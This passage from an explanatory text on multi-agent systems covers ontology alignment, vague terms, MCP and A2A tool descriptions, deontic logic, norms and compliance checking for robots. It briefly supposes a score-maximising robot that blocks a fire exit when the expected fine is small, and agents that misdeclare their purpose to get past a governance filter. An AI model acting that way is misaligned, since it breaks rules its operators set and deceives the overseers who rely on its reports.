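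Even FIPA's example of a strong translation depends on how one reads the English axioms. In the English ontology, a citrus fruit is "either a Lemon or an Orange", while the French one also includes grapefruit. If the English axioms only place lemons and oranges under citrus, they remain true in French. If they also rule out any other citrus fruit, the translation wrongly excludes grapefruit.

A weak translation can be dangerous for robots even when it produces no contradiction. Suppose the dispatcher's ontology has a class FragileCrate and R1's has only Crate. An alignment can translate FragileCrate as Crate, since every fragile crate is a crate. Everything R1 receives is then true, and a reasoner detects no contradiction, but the translation has lost the information that the crate is fragile, so R1 may stack another crate on top. A task manager can guard against this by rejecting weak translations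 for any term that affects how a robot handles an object.

FIPA acknowledges that translating between ontologies and finding a shared one are very difficult in general and not always possible. It therefore requires an ontology agent only to be able to communicate about these tasks, and the agent may reply that it cannot do them.

### The same term for different things

Agents that share an ontology may still name individual objects differently. Suppose robots R1 and R2 each number crates in the order their cameras detect them. Both use the class Crate correctly, but R1's "crate7" may be R2's "crate3". *A UML profile and mapping for the generation of ontology-specific content languages* argues that an ontology for distributed agents should describe, for each concept, how to tell whether two references are to the same object and how agents refer to it. Crates, for example, could be identified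 by barcode. OWL 2 lets an author declare the barcode a key, so that a reasoner treats two named crates with the same barcode as one. If the ontology also allows each crate only one barcode, and the robots use "crate7" for crates with different barcodes, the reasoner reports a contradiction when somebody combines their data.

Vague relations cause a similar problem. Suppose R1 has an arm and asks R2 to park near a crate so that R1 can load the crate onto R2. Both robots use the term "near", but R1's software defines it as within 0.5 m and R2's as within 2 m. R2 drives towards the crate, stops 2 m away and reports that it is near. R1 measures the distance, concludes that R2 has not arrived, and waits.

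They disagree about every distance d in the range 0.5 < d ≤ 2. If R2 instead stopped at a random point within 2 m of the crate, on open floor and with each point equally likely, the chance that R1 would agree is the ratio of the two areas:

π(0.5)² / π(2)² = 1/16

R1 would accept about 6% of the positions that R2 classifies as near. Adopting the smaller distance everywhere would solve the problem for this job but could make other jobs more dangerous. For example, if the instruction is "stop when a person is near", R2 stops 2 m away, while R1 keeps driving until the person is within 0.5 m.

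The ontology might contain an axiom that "near" is symmetric, so that if R2 is near the crate, the crate is near R2. Both robots' interpretations satisfy it, so a reasoner has nothing to object to. The ontology needs a number:

NearReading ≡ DistanceReading ⊓ ∃inMetres.[≤ 0.5]

This axiom treats each measured distance as an individual because OWL cannot define a relation between two objects by a threshold on their distance. If R2's manufacturer added the same axiom with 2 in place of 0.5, and each reading could have only one value, a reading of 1.2 m would produce a contradiction, making the conflict visible before anyone loaded a crate.

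The definition of "near" must also state which points to measure the distance between. If R2's centre is 0.4 m from its front edge and the crate's centre is 0.3 m from its side, their centres cannot come closer than 0.7 m when R2 approaches head-on. If "near" has a limit below 0.7 m, measured between centres, R2 can never be near the crate in that direction. Each robot also needs a correct grounding, a mapping from the term to what its sensors detect. For a single job, it may be simpler to drop "near" and request a gap of at most 0.5 m between the robot's edge and the crate's.

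### Agent cards and tool descriptions

Developers of language-model agents have returned to the problem of how a program can describe its abilities to programs it has not worked with before. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect language-model applications with outside tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents delegate work to one another. Both protocols specify the form of messages in detail but leave most of the vocabulary to free text, although A2A also defines states for a task, such as working, completed and failed.

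An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. A tool for the warehouse might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "move_crate",
  "description": "Moves a crate and leaves it near the given bay.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "crate":       { "type": "string" },
      "bay":         { "type": "string" },
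      "max_minutes": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["crate", "bay"]
  }
}
```

A program can use the schema to reject a call that omits the bay or gives a negative time limit, much as a SHACL validator rejects incomplete data. The schema does not define what a crate is, when the minutes start or how close counts as "near". MCP also has optional yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or whether it may destroy something. These hints have a fixed meaning, but under the 2025 specification, clients must not trust them unless they trust the server.

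A2A descriptions are less formal still. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's name, address, accepted data formats and skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and may include example requests. A program can check whether a skill accepts plain text or images, but the description, tags and examples are free text written by the agent's developer. Neither protocol has a standard field for a logical precondition or effect like those in SO-MRS, so a conventional planner cannot work out from the cards alone whether one agent's result meets another's needs.

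Free text has an advantage when the client is a language model. The model can probably recognise that "carries boxes to the loading area" describes a suitable skill for the crate, even if nobody has written an alignment between "box" and "crate". But two models may interpret "near" differently, as R1 and R2 did, and a reasoner cannot detect the difference from free text.

Developers can move some of the meaning into the part that a program checks. In the example, they could add a required input called max_gap_metres with an upper limit of 0.5. A validator would then reject a call that set it to 2. A2A also lets agents declare extensions, each identified by a web address. A group of developers could use an extension to name a shared ontology, as FIPA's ontology field does, but they would still have to write that ontology and make their agents follow it.

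## Norms: what agents must, may and must not do

Two warehouse robots that agree on what "crate" and "near" mean could still stack crates in front of a fire exit. The operator can forbid this with a norm, a rule stating what an agent in some role must, may or must not do. An obligation requires an action or a result, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it without requiring it.

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden (*Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). It usually starts from one operator, O, where Op means "it is obligatory that p". An action p is forbidden if O¬p is true, meaning that not doing p is obligatory. It is permitted if O¬p is not true.

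### Rules that define and rules that regulate

A regulative norm states an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, such as "robots must not block a fire exit". A warehouse robot's camera can detect a crate 0.8 m from a door, but it cannot directly detect "blocking a fire exit", so the warehouse also needs constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a crate within 1 m of a fire exit counts as blocking it while people are in the building.

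*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a shop with an item without paying, which counts as stealing. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, leaving with the unpaid item is a brute fact and the theft is an institutional fact. Software agents also depend on rules about what counts as what. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021) points out that sending a message in an auction can count as making a bid.

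Designers can also use constitutive norms to define difficult words such as "safety" for a particular system, according to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). These definitions strongly affect what agents may do. If somebody changes the distance that counts as blocking an exit from 1 m to 0.2 m, the robots may leave crates much closer to the door. The prohibition on blocking exits stays the same, so a supervisor who reviews only the prohibitions will miss the change.

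### Why a norm is not an axiom

An OWL axiom can express many constitutive norms, because "counts as" often works like "is a kind of". Regulative norms are harder, since an agent can break them. This also separates them from physical limits and from goals:

| Statement about robot R2 | Kind | If things turn out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The operator wants crate7 in bay 4 | Goal | The job is unfinished |
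| R2 must not block a fire exit | Norm | R2 has broken a rule |
| R2 cannot lift more than 50 kg | Physical limit | The data or the limit must be wrong |

R2 could reach its goal while breaking the norm, for example by leaving other crates at the exit on its way to bay 4.

Suppose an author writes the norm as an axiom, WarehouseRobot ⊑ ¬∃blocks.FireExit, meaning that no warehouse robot blocks a fire exit. If R2 then blocks one, the data contradict the axiom, and the reasoner reports that the ontology is inconsistent, when the author wanted it to conclude that R2 had broken a rule. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) is based on this distinction between contradictions, which are illogical, and violations of rules, which are logically possible.

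Obligations cause a different problem. If an author writes that every medicine robot delivers some medicine, and one robot misses its delivery, an OWL reasoner infers that a delivery happened but wasn't recorded, instead of reporting a failure. It treats mug2's missing temperature reading the same way.

Physical limits affect what a norm requires. In one of Robaldo and Pozzato's examples, John parks in Sketty, where drivers must pay £3 and the parking meter accepts only cash, so he has to pay in cash. If the government later prohibited cash payments, he would break one rule by paying and the other by not paying, and Robaldo and Pozzato argue that nobody should punish him for either. To reach that conclusion, software must represent the meter's limit separately from the rules about payment.

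### Norms as objects

OWL has no operators for "must" or "may". An author can treat the norm itself as an individual, much like the handover of the mug:

```
norm1   type        Obligation
norm1   addressee   wardRobot
norm1   action      deliverMedicine
norm1   condition   medicineOrdered
norm1   deadline    08:00
```

The statements that link roles to missions in MOISE+ have a similar structure, as do the norms in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), which link roles, actions and objects. The ontology stays consistent whether or not the robot delivers the medicine, and a program can retrieve every obligation that applies to wardRobot. But, as with HotVessel, a reasoner does not use the ordinary meaning of the name Obligation, so renaming the class Suggestion would not change its inferences.

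Other software has to supply the missing meaning:

| Part of the norm | What the software must settle |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Which outcomes count as fulfilling it and which as violating it |
| Addressee | Which agent has the role at the moment |
| Action | Which recorded events count as performing it |
| Condition | When the norm becomes active, and what to do if the facts are unknown |
| Deadline | Whether a late action still counts |

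W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) is a standard for expressing terms of use for content and services. ODRL stands for Open Digital Rights Language. Each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. It has an action and, where needed, a target, an "assigner" who issues the rule, an "assignee" who receives it, and constraints such as a final date. W3C also provides an OWL ontology of these concepts.

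W3C's *formal semantics*, an unfinished companion draft, states that neither the ontology nor the standard's text accurately describes how a program should evaluate a rule. The draft therefore defines evaluation separately. The evaluator receives a policy, a description of the state of the world and, where relevant, a requested action. A prohibition is active while its constraints hold, and an agent violates it by performing the prohibited action during that time. In the draft's example, an agreement prohibits someone from archiving a photo album before 2025, so archiving it in 2024 is a violation.

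The draft covers obligations less completely. In one example, a party owes 500 euros and has not paid. The result is "not-set" instead of "violated", which makes sense because the obligation, like a goal with no deadline, could still be met later. The draft also has an optional setting for actions that a policy neither permits nor prohibits, so two evaluators with different settings may give different answers about the same policy.

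### IEEE 7007-2021

In November 2021, IEEE published a much broader ontology of norms as IEEE 7007-2021, an active standard for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems (IEEE, 2021). Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) explain its design in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. One of them, Edson Prestes, chairs the working group that developed the standard.

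The standard has a small top-level ontology and four subdomains:

| Ontology | Main concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Physical and abstract things, situations, processes, plans | Cooking is a process |
| Norms and ethical principles | Norms, ethical theories, agents' plans and actions | A care robot follows a theory of medical duty |
| Data privacy and protection | Personal data, consent, access policies | A patient lets a hospital use his medical record |
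| Transparency and accountability | Explanations, their audience and its concerns | A nurse asks why a medicine was late |
| Ethical violation management | Violations, monitors, responsibility | An operator reports that a robot broke a norm |

The working group designed the top-level ontology only to support the other four ontologies, although its categories resemble those of SUMO. The binding definitions are axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a notation for first-order logic. The standard represents consent as a relation between three things, which first-order logic allows, whereas OWL would need an extra individual for each act of consent. But first-order logic is undecidable. Houghtaling and colleagues translated the ontologies into OWL DL to make them easier to adopt. The translation covers the concepts and relations but only some of the axioms, so a reasoner using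 the OWL version will miss some consequences of the standard.

In the ontology, an agent perceives a situation and selects a plan from a repertoire that an ethical theory may restrict. The plan's actions should satisfy the norms that the theory prescribes. The ontology also has a category for the reason behind an action. For example, if an elderly person refuses medicine, a care robot can accept the refusal and cite the principle of autonomy as its reason.

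This account is broad enough that Houghtaling and colleagues apply it even to an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby, on the grounds that its programmers built a rule into the code. Describing a robot in these terms therefore reveals little about how it reasons.

The standard does not specify which conduct is ethical. It contains no particular norms, endorses no ethical theory, and leaves the implementation to engineers. A hospital could use it to describe a robot that must serve the richest patients first, and a reasoner would report no error. An "ethical dilemma" is a situation in which norms for a planned action conflict, or in which no option is clearly acceptable. Houghtaling and colleagues suggest that a system built on the standard could work out which dilemmas it faces "and how to address them". The category helps with recording a dilemma, but the norms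 and priorities needed to resolve it have to come from outside the standard.

Under the standard, when a monitor (a person, a robot or a software component) detects a violation, someone in authority assigns responsibility and justifies the decision. For example, if a care robot gives medicine late because of a badly assembled part, the authority can cite that cause and assign responsibility to the company that designed the robot. The axioms do not allow anyone to hold an autonomous system solely responsible. Houghtaling and colleagues reason that such a system has no legal personality, cannot tell right from wrong, and would not be affected by punishment.

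Their worked example is a robot that advises emergency teams during floods. It has two norms: deploy emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and do not evacuate people into an unsafe area. They write these in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which adds if-then rules to OWL. The prohibition amounts to:

Unsafe(area) ∧ destination(action, area) ∧ constrains(norm, action) ⇒ activated(norm) ∧ disabled(action)

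The rule marks an evacuation as disabled if it would take people to an area recorded as unsafe. The planning software still has to read this mark and withhold the recommendation. A bigger problem is that, as with the vessel whose temperature nobody has checked, the rule doesn't apply if nobody has assessed the destination, so the evacuation remains available. A cautious designer would permit evacuation only to areas recorded as safe.

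Houghtaling and colleagues adapted this scenario from earlier work and report no trial with a robot or an emergency team. They expect the ontologies to be better validated as people build and deploy applications. The same IEEE working group is building on the standard in project P7007.1, an ontology of risks from AI systems. The new ontology's definitions must comply with those in 7007.

### A duty that arises when another is broken

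Suppose a hospital gives its medicine robot three rules, and the robot then fails to deliver:

1. The robot must deliver the medicine.
2. It must be the case that if the robot delivers the medicine, it does not alert the nurse.
3. If the robot does not deliver the medicine, it must alert the nurse.
4. The robot does not deliver the medicine.

The rules in this list don't seem contradictory. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the agent has broken another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the logical problem with such obligations in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a promise to help a friend on Friday and a duty to apologise on Saturday if you didn't help.

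Let d mean that the robot delivers the medicine and a that it alerts the nurse. A natural translation into Standard Deontic Logic is:

```
1.  O d
2.  O(d → ¬a)
3.  ¬d → O a
4.  ¬d
```

Lines 1 and 2 make delivering obligatory and make it obligatory that, if the agent delivers, it does not alert. Together they imply that not alerting is obligatory (O¬a). Lines 3 and 4 imply that alerting is obligatory (Oa). Standard Deontic Logic has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so these four sensible sentences lead to a contradiction.

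Dropping that axiom doesn't help much. The robot would still have both a duty to alert the nurse and a duty not to, which nobody intended. In this family of logics, one such conflict also makes every action both obligatory and forbidden.

Another option is to translate the rules differently. If line 2 becomes d → O¬a, it follows from line 4 alone, because classical logic treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬d → a), it follows from line 1, but so does "it must be the case that if the robot does not deliver the medicine, it plays music". Either change removes the contradiction but makes a rule that the hospital needs redundant. Even without the axiom, the original translation also implies O(d ∧ a), which requires the robot both to deliver the medicine and to alert the nurse that it hasn't.

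José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separating ideal obligations from actual ones. The robot's ideal obligation is to deliver the medicine and not alert the nurse. Once it is settled that the robot won't deliver the medicine, its actual obligation is to alert her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since no agent can satisfy both. It adds that the two seem to differ only in when they are in force.

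An engineer can use this difference in timing when writing norms as objects:

| Norm | When it is active | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the medicine | From the order | 08:00 |
| Do not alert the nurse | After the delivery | None |
| Alert the nurse | From 08:00, if there has been no delivery | 08:05 |

The duty to alert the nurse and the duty not to are never active at the same time, and the software checks each norm against the record without combining the norms in the way that led to the contradiction. This works for most failed deliveries, but the conditions need care. If the robot's wheel breaks at 07:30, the nurse should hear about it immediately, not at 08:00. The software also needs a rule for interpreting a missing delivery record. If it treats every missing record as a missed delivery, a network fault could cause a false alarm, and the nurse might give the patient a second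 dose.

Timing cannot separate duties that apply at the same moment. Suppose a robot must stay out of a corridor at night. If it stays out, its warning light must be off, and if it goes in, the light must be on. While the robot is in the corridor, it is breaking one duty and must follow another. Software can still check the light and the location separately, but these duties lead to the same contradiction in Standard Deontic Logic.

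ODRL can express a duty like the nurse's alert as a "consequence", a further duty that arises if a party does not fulfil an obligation. W3C requires the party to then fulfil both. This works for an unpaid bill with a fine, but a robot that missed a dose would have to alert the nurse and still give the patient the dose late, when it may no longer be safe. A consequence also cannot have its own consequence, so a hospital could not use this form to specify what must happen if the robot fails to alert the nurse.

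### Moving a piano

The medicine robot has the duty, carries out the action and is the subject of any complaint. When a norm applies to a group, different agents can hold these three positions. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) gives the example of a removal company contracted to move everything in a house, including a piano. The company can't move the piano itself, so it hires a specialist. If the piano is still in the house after the deadline, the customer will blame the company.

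They distinguish the addressee, to whom the norm applies, the actor, who should carry it out, and the responsible party, who makes sure that this happens and takes the blame if it doesn't:

| Norm | Addressee | Actor | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the piano | Removal company | Subcontractor | Removal company |
| Children under 16 must attend school | Children | Children | Parents |
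| Every meeting must have public minutes | The meeting | Secretary | Chair |
| The class must clean the room together | The class | The class | The class |

The norm "group G must achieve φ" leaves out two of these positions. It also doesn't specify whether each member must act, one member is enough, or all must act together. Four robots lifting a piano have to lift at the same moment, while four reviewers can each write a review at any time before the deadline.

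Aldewereld and colleagues attach all three positions to the obligation and add a deadline. Under their definition, either the actor brings about the result before the deadline and there is never a violation, or the deadline passes and a violation is recorded along with the actor, the addressee and the responsible party. Read literally, this means the company has broken its obligation even if the customer's friends move the piano a day early, because the actor did not bring about the result. A customer who only wants the piano moved would need a different definition.

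Aldewereld and colleagues generally require a party that is responsible for another actor's conduct to have power over that actor, as a company has over its subcontractor. Otherwise the party would be blamed for something it could not influence. They also assume that actors can do what the norm requires, which they call "a very strong assumption". A robot team could test this assumption with Martorana and colleagues' comparison of affordances.

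ODRL doesn't fully separate these positions. In one example, Billie may play a song if somebody pays Sony 5 euros, but the duty to pay names nobody. Under the published standard, such a duty takes its parties from the permission, so Billie has to pay. W3C's later draft lets someone else pay, because a company might pay for its employees. The standard takes precedence over the draft, but the draft's reading is probably closer to what Sony wants.

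### Exceptions and priorities

Most norms have exceptions. A hospital might prohibit robots from entering an isolation ward but require one to enter to deliver emergency medicine. A norm is defeasible if a stronger one can override it. OWL cannot directly express such norms, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If the ontology classifies every robot in the ward as a violator, adding a statement about the emergency does not change that classification.

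The author can write the exception into the general rule:

RobotInWard ⊓ ¬OnEmergencyTask ⊑ Violator

Now the reasoner will identify a violation only if it can prove that the robot is not on an emergency task, so it reaches no verdict if nobody has recorded the task. The author also has to edit the general rule whenever the hospital adds an exception.

Robaldo and Pozzato review several alternatives. One keeps OWL and puts exceptions in special subclasses. Another uses rules with explicit priorities, based on an extension of SHACL. Critics of both point out that some norms involve time or totals, such as a limit of three deliveries an hour, and need the more expressive query language SPARQL. The computation needed for reasoning is easier to limit in OWL, so an engineer has to weigh that advantage against the norms OWL can't express.

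Priorities can also be part of the normative system. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* defines such a system as a triple ⟨C, R, >⟩, where C is the set of constitutive norms, R is the set of regulative norms, and > ranks norms that conflict. If the emergency rule ranks above the ban on entering the ward, a robot carrying emergency medicine violates no norm by entering.

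ODRL offers a cruder choice for a whole policy. Permissions can override prohibitions, prohibitions can override permissions, or, by default, any conflict voids the entire policy. In an example from the standard, one policy permits a party to use a document, and another prohibits printing it. Printing is a kind of use, and both policies are set so that permissions override prohibitions. The party may therefore print the document, even though many people would read the specific ban on printing as an exception to the general permission.

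Sometimes two norms conflict and neither is stronger. Robaldo and Pozzato imagine a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. The fire obliges people to leave and the storm obliges them to stay, so they break a rule whatever they do. Robaldo and Pozzato want software to report such conflicts to the people who write the rules, who can then revise them. A robot in the building can't wait for a revision. Its designers might have it stand still and call for help, but it would then meet the obligation to stay and break the obligation to leave.

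### Regimentation and enforcement

Designers can uphold a system's norms through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible for the agent. Under enforcement, the agent can still take the action, but the system detects it and responds, for example with a fine. Papers differ in how they use these terms, and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) treats regimentation as one type of enforcement and calls the other type "regulated".

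Regimentation is most justified when harm is immediate and irreversible. A fine cannot undo the injury when a robot arm strikes a person, so it makes sense to limit the arm's speed in the hardware. The Moise software also uses regimentation in the search team when it rejects R3's request to be a relay as well as a scout.

Software agents are often easy to regiment because their actions pass through a program that can refuse them. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a shared knowledge base that notifies agents about new text on subjects they follow. Under a constitutive norm, text counts as validated once it passes a review. A regulative norm restricts who may receive it, for example by excluding marketing agents if the contributor has objected to marketing. A filter applies both norms before the system sends any notifications.

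Johnson tested the system with 1,000 synthetic pieces of text and 93 subscriptions. Without the filter, it sent 158 notifications, 78 of which broke the policy. With the filter, it sent only the other 80. This confirms that the filter applied the rule as written, since Johnson used the same rule to count violations. But the rule excludes only agents that declare their purpose as "marketing", so an agent that declares a "mixed" purpose still receives the text, even if it uses some of it for marketing. Johnson acknowledges that the filter also relies on agents to declare their purpose truthfully.

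Regimentation also prevents violations that people would want. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to speed in an emergency. A car with a fixed maximum speed can't do so, whereas a driver who faces a fine can speed and explain later. Designers could program an exception for emergencies, but they would have to anticipate each kind. The main arguments for enforcement are this inflexibility and the practical point, made in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Obligations are especially hard to regiment, because a filter that blocks actions can keep a robot out of a ward but can't make it deliver medicine.

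Enforcement works only if the response to a violation influences the agent. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats sanctions essentially as fines. Suppose a robot chooses whatever maximises its expected score, and the fine for blocking a fire exit is 20 points. If the operator detects one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so the robot will block the exit whenever doing so saves time worth more than 2 points. The operator can strengthen the deterrent by raising the fine or improving detection. Further norms can also enforce a norm. In *Governing Governance*, a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and the guard should put a passenger who refuses to pay off the train.

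A system also needs a way to detect violations. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* describes systems in which the agents monitor one another and others in which an institution monitors them. If the agents do it, their programmers have to build monitoring into them, which is difficult when the robots come from different manufacturers. A single central monitor avoids this requirement but can become a bottleneck, so some designs divide the institution's work among several monitors.

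## Checking behaviour against norms

An ontology alone is rarely enough to decide whether an agent's behaviour broke a norm, because it usually describes what is true at a given moment, while a norm restricts what happens over time. Suppose a shop requires customers to pay before they take the goods. The triples "robot1 paidFor battery1" and "robot1 has battery1" are the same whichever event came first, so they don't show whether robot1 followed the rule.

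In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti define each norm as a set of allowed trajectories. A trajectory is a record over time, so it includes the order of events. An agent's behaviour complies with a norm if its trajectory is in the norm's set.

### Institutions, domains and groundings

The framework first describes the rules of a social situation without mentioning any particular robot, person or object. This description is called an institution, and it has four parts:

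⟨Artifacts, Roles, Actions, Norms⟩

In a shop, the artifacts are the goods and a form of payment, the roles are buyer and seller, and the actions include paying and handing over the goods. Most norms apply a qualifier such as "must" to a role, an action and an artifact, as in must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm). Another role can take the artifact's place, as when a catcher must catch a runner. A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role.

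The rules apply in a domain, ⟨A, O, B, F, R⟩, which describes a concrete setting:

- A is the set of agents, which can be robots or people.
- O is the set of physical objects.
- B is the set of behaviours, such as "give" and "take".
- F is the set of affordances, each recording that a certain agent can perform a certain behaviour with a certain object or agent.
- R is the set of state variables, such as the position of a ball or whether a behaviour is active.

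A grounding maps the institution to the domain. Tomic and colleagues use a small trade between a Nao robot and a person called Sally:

| In the institution | In the domain |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Nao |
| Seller | Sally |
| Pay, GiveGoods | give |
| ReceivePayment, ReceiveGoods | take |
| PayForm | cash |
| Goods | battery |

The behaviour "give" counts as paying when the buyer does it and as handing over goods when the seller does it. Groundings therefore serve the same function as constitutive norms. They also make institutions reusable. For example, children can ground a football institution by choosing two trees as goal posts, while a robot league can ground the same institution in its own field and players.

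An agent can have only one role in a grounding, so the search robot could not be both scout and mapper unless the designer created a combined role for it.

### What "must" and "before" mean

A trajectory is a pair (I, τ), where I is an interval of time and τ(t) is the state of the domain at time t. Let Agents(role) be the agents that have a role, and let Behaviours(act) be the behaviours that count as an action. The norm must(role, act, art) then allows these trajectories:

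```
{ (I, τ) : for every a in Agents(role)
           there are b in Behaviours(act) and t in I
           such that active(b, a) is true in τ(t) }
```

An obligation requires every agent in the role to perform the action at least once. This definition does not specify the artifact, so Nao would meet its obligation to pay by giving Sally anything. A separate norm, "use", requires that whenever the buyer pays, the artifact counts as a form of payment.

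The norm before((role₁, act₁, art₁), (role₂, act₂, art₂)) allows these trajectories:

```
{ (I, τ) : for all a₁ in Agents(role₁), a₂ in Agents(role₂),
           b₁ in Behaviours(act₁), b₂ in Behaviours(act₂)
           and t₁, t₂ in I,
           if active(b₁, a₁) is true in τ(t₁)
           and active(b₂, a₂) is true in τ(t₂), then t₁ < t₂ }
```

If both actions happen, the first has to come before the second. The norm doesn't require either to happen, so a buyer who takes the battery and never pays satisfies it. Only the "must" norm rules out that theft. The formula is also stricter than most shops would want. A customer who pays for a battery, takes it and then pays for a second one breaks the norm, because the second payment comes after the customer took the first battery. A designer could avoid this by checking each purchase as a separate trajectory.

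These formulas are examples, and designers can write others. For instance, a different "must" could require an action to continue the whole time.

### Admissible groundings and adherent trajectories

Before checking any behaviour, a program can check whether the chosen agents could meet their obligations. A "must" norm is executable if

∀a ∈ Agents(role) ∃b ∈ Behaviours(act) ∃o ∈ Objects(art) : (a, b, o) ∈ F

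where Objects(art) is the set of objects that count as the artifact. Each agent in the role needs at least one suitable behaviour that it can perform with at least one suitable object. A grounding is admissible if all its obligations are executable and the number of agents in each role is within the limits. Both conditions are necessary. If nobody is the buyer, the formula is true because there is no agent to test, and only the cardinality norm, which requires exactly one buyer, exposes the problem.

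Nao can be the buyer because F contains (Nao, give, cash). The domain also includes a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, but making it the buyer would be inadmissible because F lists nothing it can do. As with the kitchen robots, this conclusion assumes that the list of affordances is complete.

A trajectory is adherent if the grounding is admissible and the trajectory is in the allowed set of every norm. An admissible grounding doesn't guarantee that an adherent trajectory exists. If the shop added a second norm that buyers must receive the goods before paying, Nao could still perform each action, but no sequence of these actions would satisfy both norms.

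### A sale and a refund

Tomic and colleagues turn the check into a constraint-satisfaction problem. A solution to such a problem gives each variable one of its possible values and meets every constraint on which values can occur together. The variables are the state variables over time, and each norm is a constraint. To check a trajectory, a program adds constraints that fix every variable to its recorded values. The problem then has a solution exactly when the trajectory adheres to the norms.

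Checking every moment separately would take too long, so the program divides time into intervals during which a value stays the same. In the trade example, "Nao is giving" is false at time 1, true from 2 to 3 and false at 4, so it needs three entries no matter how finely the clock divides time.

Two versions of the trade differ only in the last step:

| Time | Sale | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |
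| 2 | Nao gives cash | Nao gives cash |
| 3 | Nao gives cash, Sally takes it | Nao gives cash, Sally takes it |
| 4 | Sally gives a battery, Nao takes it | Sally gives the cash back, Nao takes it |

The program compares each with the norms:

| Norm | Sale | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| must: buyer pays and receives goods, seller receives payment and gives goods | Pass | Pass |
| before: buyer pays before receiving goods | Pass | Pass |
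| use: the payment given and taken is cash | Pass | Pass |
| use: the goods given and taken are the battery | Pass | Fail |

The refund passes all four "must" norms because Sally gives something and Nao takes something. It fails only because cash does not count as goods. Without the "use" norms, the program would accept the refund as a completed sale. The norms also do not set a price, so Nao could pay with a single coin.

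A planner can use the same constraints to search for a trajectory that satisfies all the norms, if the values of the state variables are left open. Tomic and colleagues list harder problems they leave unsolved, such as inferring that a person is the goalkeeper from their position in front of a goal, or learning what a norm means by watching people follow it.

### A game of catch

The demonstration with real robots used a children's game. Letters are marked on the floor, and a runner has to visit each letter and say a word that begins with it before moving on. A catcher follows and wins by reaching the runner in time.

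The team had a Turtlebot and a robot called mbot. The Turtlebot could drive to any of four letters. The mbot could only follow radio tags in the floor towards a tag reader, which the team mounted under another robot or in a shoe. Because it could chase a runner but not find a letter, the team made it the catcher. A planner produced a plan from the norms, and a program called the Institution Manager, which held the institution and its grounding, sent the plan to both robots. To let a child play, the team changed only the runner's grounding, and a photograph in the paper shows the child and the mbot playing together.

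This is good evidence that people can reuse an institution with different players, but much weaker evidence that the players followed the norms. The paper doesn't report how many games they played or how often the executed trajectories followed the norms. The planner built the norms into its plan, but a robot can depart from a plan, and the child had no plan to follow.

The formal description also differs from the game. Tomic and colleagues intend the runner to visit every letter, but "must" requires only one visit, to any letter. A runner who said one word at one letter would meet both obligations.

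The other problem concerns admissibility. Because the catcher must catch another agent, the definition requires an affordance such as (mbot, followGradient, turtlebot). The published list contains only (mbot, followGradient, RFIDFloor), which refers to the floor. The paper explains in prose that this affordance covers following anyone with a tag reader, but a program that compares the triples would reject the grounding. Adding one affordance would fix this. A designer who ran the check would find this mistake, but not the one about the letters, because the weaker obligation is consistent.

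### When the record is wrong

Even if the formulas are right, the recorded trajectory that a program checks may be wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot must not enter occupied rooms. A trajectory is allowed if, whenever the robot is in a room, "occupied" is false for that room. The recorded value of "occupied" comes from a detector, which can make mistakes.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers. The detector misses 2% of occupied rooms, and over a year the robot tries to enter an occupied room 500 times. The rule should block or flag all 500 entries. The expected number that it misses is

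500 × 0.02 = 10

The software blocks about 490 entries. In the other 10 or so, the robot enters while somebody is inside, but the log records the room as empty. A program that checks the log is therefore correct that the log contains no violations, though it misses the ones that occurred during these entries.

If the misses are independent, the chance of a year without a miss is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Writing the norm more precisely would not help, since the program already applies it correctly. A second detector with the same error rate would reduce the expected number of misses to 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2, but only if the two fail independently. Two cameras would probably both miss a person in a dark room. The supervisor can't estimate the error rate from the log and would need separate evidence, such as complaints or spot checks.

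Researchers have started to account for incomplete and noisy observations in the theory of runtime verification. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proves two results about when a verdict based on partial information would also hold with full information, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) addresses noisy observations. Engineers can use such results to judge when to trust a verdict, but someone still has to find out what the sensors miss.

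### Logs, monitors and proofs

An engineer can check a finished log, monitor the agents while they run, or prove something about them beforehand. These methods examine different sets of trajectories:

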